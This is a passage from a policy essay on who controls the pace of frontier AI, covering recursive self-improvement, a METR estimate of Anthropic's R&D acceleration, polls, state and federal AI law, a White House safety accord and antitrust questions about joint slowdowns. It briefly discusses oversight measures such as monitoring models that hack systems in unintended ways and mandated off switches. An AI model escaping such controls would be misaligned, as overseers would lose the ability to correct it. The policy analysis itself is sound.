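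Labor's share of income is an obvious measure to watch, though a further fall would not prove that AI was replacing workers, because the share was falling long before ChatGPT appeared. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of US output for more than a century, but in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that it had been trending downward for about 25 years.

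The US government still depends heavily on people's work. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes raise more than four-fifths of federal revenue, while the corporate income tax raises about a tenth. Gradual disempowerment is still a forecast, and these shares would have to change a great deal before it came true.

### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose two developers each double their AI's capability every six months, measured, for example, by the length of the tasks it can complete. A developer with a three-month lead is half a doubling ahead, so its AI is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as the other's. The ratio stays the same as long as both keep the same pace.

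Now suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to cut the leader's doubling time to three months, while the follower still needs six. After t months the ratio is

2^(0.5 + t/3 − t/6).

After a year, the leader's AI is about 5.7 times as capable as the follower's. If a law halved both developers' pace during that year, the leader's AI would double in capability every six months and the follower's every twelve, and the leader's would end the year about 2.8 times as capable as the follower's.

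| | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Ratio | Months the follower is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 6 months | 5.7 | 4 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Leader speeds up to 3 months | 22.6 | 4 | 5.7 | 15 |
| Leader speeds up, then law halves both rates | 5.7 | 2 | 2.8 | 18 |

(The follower starts at 1 and the leader at 1.4. The last column is the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level.)

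Even with the law, the leader completes two doublings for each of the follower's, so the ratio still reaches 5.7, but after two years instead of one. A uniform slowdown delays the growth of the leader's advantage but does not prevent it. It also leaves the follower more months behind, though closer in capability, because the follower takes longer to make the same progress.

A rule aimed at the acceleration would do more. If the law stopped the leader from using its newest AI for research, and the leader's doubling time stayed at six months, the ratio would stay at 1.4. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period is a milder rule of the same kind.

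### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence that such an acceleration has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks into one index and estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

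METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, slowing the company.

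The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. Readers have to trust METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster.

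METR examined only one company, which is the most important limitation when judging whether power is becoming concentrated. In the example above, the ratio grows because only the leader speeds up. OpenAI and Google also use AI in their research. If they have sped up as much as Anthropic, they are keeping pace with it, though developers without such good models may be falling behind all three.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would take about 27 months if each took a fifth less time than the one before, but about 13 years if each took a fifth longer because researchers had already found the easy improvements.

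Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the question into three steps: whether better models do much more research, whether more research labor helps when computing power is limited, and whether the extra effort still produces better models. He thinks METR's evidence makes the first step much more likely than he had believed. The evidence also counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out any increase in labor, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in computing power. But he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, and that after full automation progress "could go either way."

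### How quickly rivals catch up

Fast imitation can limit a lead even if the leader speeds up. Suppose rivals can always match the leader's AI within L months, and the leader's doubling time is d months. The ratio then cannot exceed

2^(L/d).

If a follower stays four months behind, the leader's capability is at most 1.6 times the follower's when the leader's capability doubles every six months, and at most 2.5 times when it doubles every three. This ratio can therefore grow while the lag in months stays the same, but it does not grow forever.

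Open-weight models provide the best measure of how far imitators are behind the leading AI models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. The gap has hardly changed on either measure, which is evidence against a runaway lead so far.

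Other estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a single index and finds that the lag shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The two analyses disagree about the trend, since the first finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025.

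These comparisons count only models that developers have released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Imitators also can't copy a model that a company keeps in-house. Anthropic says Chinese developers used fake accounts to train on Claude's answers, which they could hardly have done if Claude had had no outside users.

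The leading closed developers are close together too. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, according to METR estimates cited by the newsletter Understanding AI. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was two months old. This large jump put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI rather than extending an existing lead.

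Falling prices spread the benefits of AI more widely. Stanford's AI Index reported that using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, explains that costs drop sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A small business can therefore afford the abilities that the best models had a year ago, but this does little to limit the power of a company that already has more advanced models.

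Computing power is harder to copy than a model. In a 2025 study published by Epoch AI, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the capacity in a sample of AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The United States had about three-quarters of the sample's total capacity. The sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but the trend suggests that private control is growing.

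A better model brings in more customers, whose money buys more computers for training the next one. An open-weight developer that gives its model away has less money for those computers. Anthropic alone has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Revenue helps pay for such commitments. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

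### Who controls Anthropic

If one AI developer did gain a lead that others could not close, it would matter a great deal who controlled that developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a special share that its seven co-founders own jointly. The share carries no right to profits, but it has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders can never outvote it on those matters.

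According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Four of the seven founders can therefore apparently decide an outcome together. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake in the company, but this will not reduce their voting power. The arrangement ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

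Anthropic's founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Nobody outside the company elects the trustees, so voters have no say unless Congress or a regulator gives them one.

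This structure could make the company safer, because investors cannot vote out managers who delay a profitable model. It also concentrates control less than Meta's structure does, since Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of Meta's votes. Unequal voting is not rare either. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

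Most of those companies, however, have no prospect of a runaway lead. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. If the plan worked and rivals could not keep up, a handful of people would control something that many governments and businesses needed. Courts and legislatures could still restrain them, but only while the state had enough independent expertise and alternatives to be willing to.

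### How a slowdown could protect today's leaders

Supporters of racing can point out that fast progress has let newcomers overtake established companies. Anthropic, founded in 2021, trailed OpenAI for years before it took the lead on some measures. If a law had halved every company's pace in 2023, OpenAI would probably have kept its lead for longer.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on what the law limits. In the first version of the example, both developers double every six months and the leader is three months ahead. If the law halves both rates, the ratio between them stays at 1.4 but the lead becomes six months. The follower's customers would have to wait twice as long for a model as good as the leader's current one, and some would leave. If the law instead sets a ceiling at the leader's current level, the leader has to stop and the follower catches up in three months.

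Of these options, a law that delayed only public releases could concentrate power the most. The leading developer could keep using its newest model for research while rivals could not imitate it and the public did not know what it could do. Anthropic's decision to hold back general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse carries some of this risk, although it may also prevent serious attacks.

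Even a ceiling would leave the leading developers with some advantages. While training was on hold, they could keep building data centers, hiring researchers and signing long contracts with customers. If the ceiling later rose, they could start the next round with more computers than anyone else. A government that wanted to slow AI down without entrenching the leaders would have to limit that buildup too, or give smaller developers access to computers during the pause.

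Supporters of open-weight models also worry that restrictions would leave the most capable AI with a few companies and officials. But continued racing would not necessarily spread power either. If the leader's research is accelerating and its rivals' is not, the leader becomes harder to catch with every month of unrestrained development.

### What measurements would tell these cases apart

A runaway lead, fast imitation and a slowdown that freezes the market should leave different patterns in the data.

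| | Capability gap | Speed of research | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway lead | Grows with each generation | Leader speeds up more than rivals | The same company stays ahead |
| Fast imitation | Stays small or stops growing | Followers repeatedly close the gap | The lead changes hands, or others follow closely |
| Frozen by a slowdown | Stays about the same | Everyone slows down equally | The order stays the same and few newcomers appear |

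Researchers would need to measure the gap in capability as well as in months, and include models that companies use only in-house. METR or a similar group could run the same assessment at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time, then publish how much each had sped up. These ratios would reveal little about any company's methods, so redacting them would be harder to justify. The tests themselves may be the bigger problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

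Delays in public disclosure also matter. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. The public learned of this in November. In the example with an accelerating leader, the ratio grows by almost 60 percent during a four-month delay like this one.

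Market data would be of little use for detecting coups or gradual disempowerment, so auditors could count how many people must agree before an AI system uses force, opens a criminal investigation or stops someone's benefits, and check whether those people ever refuse. Economists could track the share of government revenue that comes from people's work. If both numbers fell while elections and market shares looked normal, people would be losing the kind of influence that Davidson and Kulveit worry about.

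## Who decides the pace

The public could use its political influence to choose a fast pace or a slow one, so whether it controls the pace of AI is a separate question from which pace is best. Someone who wants AI to slow down can still object to Amodei choosing the speed, and someone who wants it to move fast can accept that Congress has the right to slow it. In practice, AI companies set the pace in the United States, and the president occasionally intervenes.

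### What Americans tell pollsters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls. Between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Question, in short | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% | 60% |
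| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | Should US companies stop, slow, maintain or speed up AI research and development? | 55% slow or stop | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Should US companies stop or slow work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% slow or stop | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% | – |
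| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% | 74% |

(Quinnipiac published no party figures for this question. AP-NORC counted independents who lean toward a party with that party.)

The wording of a poll question greatly affects the results. The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Their margins of error were 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference is √(2.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.3 points, and chance cannot explain the gap. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to slow down and implied that the slowdown would be temporary, which probably made a slowdown easier to support.

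Most Republicans said in three polls that AI was moving too fast, but only 41 percent told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Some people may be uneasy about how fast AI is moving without wanting anyone to slow it down.

None of the five pollsters asked whether the law should force companies to slow down, who should decide, or what people would give up for a slower pace, such as an earlier cure or some of the lead over China. The polls also don't measure how much people care. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms, but she is a Democratic congresswoman who wants to pass such rules, and Hashim thinks AI decided few votes. The polls are good evidence that a slower pace would be popular in principle, but little evidence that a 60-day waiting period would be.

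### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill included no federal rules to replace them. Many state officials from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

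Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized reporters for writing that the order blocked state laws, which a president cannot do alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. That goes slightly too far, because an agency can override state law where Congress has given it that power. But Congress has given no agency such power over AI in general.

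States kept passing AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed one on frontier models little more than a week later, and Illinois has since enacted one too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes these laws and California's as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The order may still have had some effect in Colorado, whose ban on algorithmic discrimination Trump had singled out. The state dropped that ban in May 2026, but its governor had doubted the law since he signed it in 2024.

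Only Congress can settle the matter, and it could set either a federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a federal ceiling, which doesn't. California, for example, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If Congress set a 15-day deadline, New York could keep its shorter one under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules have a democratic argument as well as a commercial one. A developer can hardly train a separate frontier model for each state, so a strict California law could set the pace for the whole country, although about seven in eight Americans cannot vote there. But that argument justifies displacing state law only if Congress makes a decision of its own. The 2025 ban would have left both the states and the federal government without a rule. The legislative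 framework the White House proposed in 2026 would also preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, which states could exceed.

### What Congress could take up in 2027

Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will expire when the new one meets in January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Three recent proposals show how far the debate has moved.

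| Proposal (2026) | Duties for developers | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), June | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care, with a federal power to block unsafe models | Federal law overrides them |
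| Outline by Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican), November | Incident reports, testing before release or broad internal use, and liability for foreseeable injuries | States can go further |

The June draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would probably have suspended much of California's frontier law. It would probably have left New York City's hiring audits alone, because they regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the September draft would have given the government more power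 but still displaced state laws. Under the November outline, which Kornbluh describes, the government would choose the testers.

Other members want narrower laws. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies and the national laboratories six months to define hazard levels for AI and safeguards for each, much as biologists classify laboratories by the danger of the germs they handle.

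The main obstacle is Trump's veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join them.

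Hashim thinks a strong bill could pass in early 2027 and that Trump, shaken by the defeat, might sign it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues instead that the veto should push Congress toward light regulation. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, and a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, according to an analyst quoted in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Even without a law, Democrats can call executives to testify under oath.

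### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed what the White House calls its Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Zuckerberg for Meta, along with the heads of Nvidia and Google, Jensen Huang and Sundar Pichai. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of its text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

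1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
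4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

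The accord has no legal force and names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, though Trump called it "morally binding." Under the four layers, the auditors report to the company's own board, so Congress and the public may never learn what they found. The layers also do not limit the pace of development, so a company could double its speed and still comply.

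A public promise can have legal consequences, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord a start, while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as a claim that the job is done.

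The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is international but just as weak. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The American accord has a firmer promise of outside audits but does not require companies to warn other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the American one, and neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call.

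### Money on both sides

AI companies can also influence who writes the law. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees (PACs) that opposes strict regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both sides spent more than these sums, which predate most of the campaign.

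AI companies also try to influence policy through lobbying. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025 on all issues, including AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Leading the Future had the larger sum, but Hashim reports that in November it lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while PACs that favor safety rules did very well. But one race in a Democratic landslide is weak evidence about the power of money. A large fund can also have influence without winning elections, if legislators avoid a subject for fear of paid attacks. Hashim expects them to be less afraid of the industry's PACs now.

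Anthropic's donation is awkward for supporters of regulation, because the company is paying to elect people who may then write the rules it must follow. Anthropic might sincerely want those rules and still benefit from them, as the theory of regulatory capture predicts.

### Should the companies decide?

The best argument for letting companies set the pace is that they know the most and can act immediately. Anthropic began its 14-day wait without asking anyone, while Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said advances in technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

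Karpf thinks Amodei's own comparison with banking shows what outside evaluators at Anthropic lack. Bank supervisors have power over a bank because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines, whereas the evaluators have access only as long as the company allows it. They would also work beside people who earn far more, in an industry where Karpf has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. The money to match that pay would presumably come from people with a stake in Anthropic, but without matching pay, many evaluators would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

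METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report for understating how much the company's progress had sped up, showing more independence than Karpf expected. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That accusation has been less fair since November, when Amodei asked for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block training. Karpf's broader objection still applies to every voluntary measure, including OpenAI's pause in September, because a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again without permission, and voters cannot remove its chief executive.

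### Making elected government faster

Kornbluh wants Congress and the states to set the rules but thinks the usual method is too slow. Under that method, Congress has often passed vague laws and left expert agencies to fill in the details. She argues that industry influence had already weakened this system before the Supreme Court let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law.

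She would therefore write specific duties and deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984. If the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards on time, companies could no longer bury the waste on land. The agency finished the last main group of standards in May 1990, just as its deadline arrived. Companies usually gain when an agency is late, but under this default they needed it to finish on time.

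A similar law for AI could bar the release of new frontier models until an agency had published safety standards. Developers would then have a reason to want standards quickly, but also to want weak ones, and an agency whose head the president could fire at will might provide them. Kornbluh proposes letting citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the law, so that a president could not simply ignore it. But a court can order an agency to publish a standard much more easily than it can judge whether the standard is good enough, especially when the science is immature.

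Money is another problem. The federal center that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year, Kornbluh reports, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. A fast deadline would achieve little if the agency could not afford to hire enough people who understand the models.

An executive branch can act quickly without being democratic. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary framework for frontier models and kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers. Voters can't use the framework to judge officials if they aren't allowed to read it.

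### A citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that ordinary people decide how fast frontier AI develops. Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote it with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Landemore describes the AI race as a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. The stag stands for a safe, shared slowdown, and the hare for a temporary lead.

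Suppose a share of the stag is worth S, a hare is worth h, and each of the other hunters stays with probability p. In a party of n hunters, it pays to stay if

pⁿ⁻¹ × S > h.

If the stag is worth twice as much as the hare, each of two hunters needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the other will hunt the stag. With four hunters, each needs to be more than 79 percent sure of every other one. Similarly, the more developers there are near the frontier, the more assurance each needs that the others will slow down too.

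Landemore argues that assurance requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can do some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are engaged by American companies and use those companies' definitions of risk. She proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

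Organizers of such assemblies usually choose members by lottery, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and let members question experts before they vote. Members do not need donations or reelection, so companies have less influence over them than over politicians. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-citizen climate convention unfiltered, but his government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

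The Irish assembly mattered because elected politicians held a referendum on its advice. No government has agreed to obey a global assembly on AI. If such an assembly had 100 members allocated by population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. Many Americans would not accept that as democratic control over American companies. The Chinese members might also be afraid to contradict their government, and then Washington would not believe them. An assembly seems more promising for advising a single legislature, for example on how much delay people would accept for a given gain in safety. Pollsters have not asked that question, and people would need more than a few minutes to answer it well.

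### When the majority is wrong

Democratic control over the pace does not guarantee a good decision. Voters may exaggerate a danger after a frightening incident, or ignore one that has not happened yet. They can also support measures that harm a minority. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, and 27 percent thought it would be bad. Police use of the technology contributed to the wrongful arrests in Detroit.

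A slowdown could harm a minority too. If it delayed a treatment for a rare disease, the patients would be too few to outvote everyone else. Supporters of racing can fairly ask why a majority of healthy people should decide how long those patients wait. Opponents can ask the same about a decision to race, which exposes people to risks that many of them voted against.

Constitutional democracies put some decisions beyond the reach of a simple majority. A court could strike down a law that restricted what people may ask a model to write, even if 77 percent of voters supported it. But few constitutions guarantee a particular speed of technological progress, so legislatures can mostly set the pace through ordinary laws. Congress could give any limit an end date, so that its supporters would have to persuade a new majority to keep it.

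Executives could also make mistakes if they decided the pace, and the people who bear the consequences would have no vote to correct those mistakes. Voters could not undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model, but they can repeal a slowdown they come to regret, though too late for some people who were waiting for a cure.

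## When competing firms agree to slow down: the antitrust question

AI companies can slow down without waiting for Congress. But if they agree with each other to do it, they may violate the Sherman Act, an 1890 law meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete.

### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

A joint slowdown can be profitable whether or not it makes anyone safer. Suppose two competing developers each have $20 billion in annual sales and spend $15 billion a year on research to keep up with each other. Ignoring other costs, each makes $5 billion. If only one cut its research to $10 billion, its models would fall behind and it would lose customers. If both did, neither would lose customers to the other, and each would make $10 billion. Customers would pay the same price for models that improved more slowly.

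The companies might spend the savings on safety, in which case their profits would not rise. But executives would have good reason to talk about safety even if the companies kept the savings.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Since almost any contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court has long applied the law only to unreasonable restraints. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the two ways courts decide what is unreasonable. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court does not ask whether there was a good reason for them. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements between competitors to limit output.

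It is less clear that slower innovation counts as lower output. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, a company could still sell as many subscriptions as it liked. But governments have acted against companies for jointly holding back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduced smog, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

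Those agreements made pollution worse, while the AI companies say theirs would protect the public. A 1978 Supreme Court ruling suggests this difference may not help them much.

### Why safety is a weak defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers did not let its members compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty work and endanger the public.

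In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. It called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and judges could not make an exception for every product that might hurt or kill people if its maker cut corners, such as cars, drugs and aircraft parts.

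Like the engineers' defense, the case for a joint slowdown treats competition as the source of the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But this could also count against the companies, because the rule of reason is about competition and a judge might give no weight at all to preventing a disaster that falls outside the market.

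The ruling still leaves room for many safety agreements. If developers adopted a common test of how much a model helps hackers, customers could compare the scores, and companies would have a reason to compete on them. An agreement not to train better models before March, however, would stop companies from competing to train them until then.

It is therefore up to Congress, rather than judges or executives, to decide whether competition in AI is too dangerous. People who want democratic control over the pace of AI may find this reassuring, even if they want a slowdown.

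### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription worth less.

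The subscribers rely on executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer, which they say Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted by publicly supporting it the same day. Amodei had written that the companies would need a government waiver for some of their safety discussions. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

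Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The complaint contains no internal documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." It does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

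The case has several weak points. Competitors often make the same decision independently, so the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs, but the companies could have spent those weeks discussing how to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face. The link to SpaceXAI is weaker because Lehane did not name it. Praising a rival's essay also does not commit a company to following its recommendations. The companies have since taken different approaches. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait, and OpenAI proposed limits on capability.

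Harm will also be hard to prove. The subscribers sued six days after the essay appeared, when the alleged agreement had hardly had time to affect any product. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before makes harm even harder to prove. The subscribers could answer that the models would have improved faster still without the agreement, but a jury would then have to estimate how much the lost improvement was worth.

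Even a small loss per subscriber could lead to large damages. If a jury decided that the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less, each subscriber would have lost $12 a year. For 10 million subscribers, that is $120 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million. The subscribers also want a court order to stop the coordination.

The court has apparently not ruled on any of this yet. If it lets the case go forward, the subscribers can demand the companies' messages and meeting notes. Those records would be much better than the public statements for determining whether the companies discussed delaying particular models or only how to test them.

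### The dispute over an exemption

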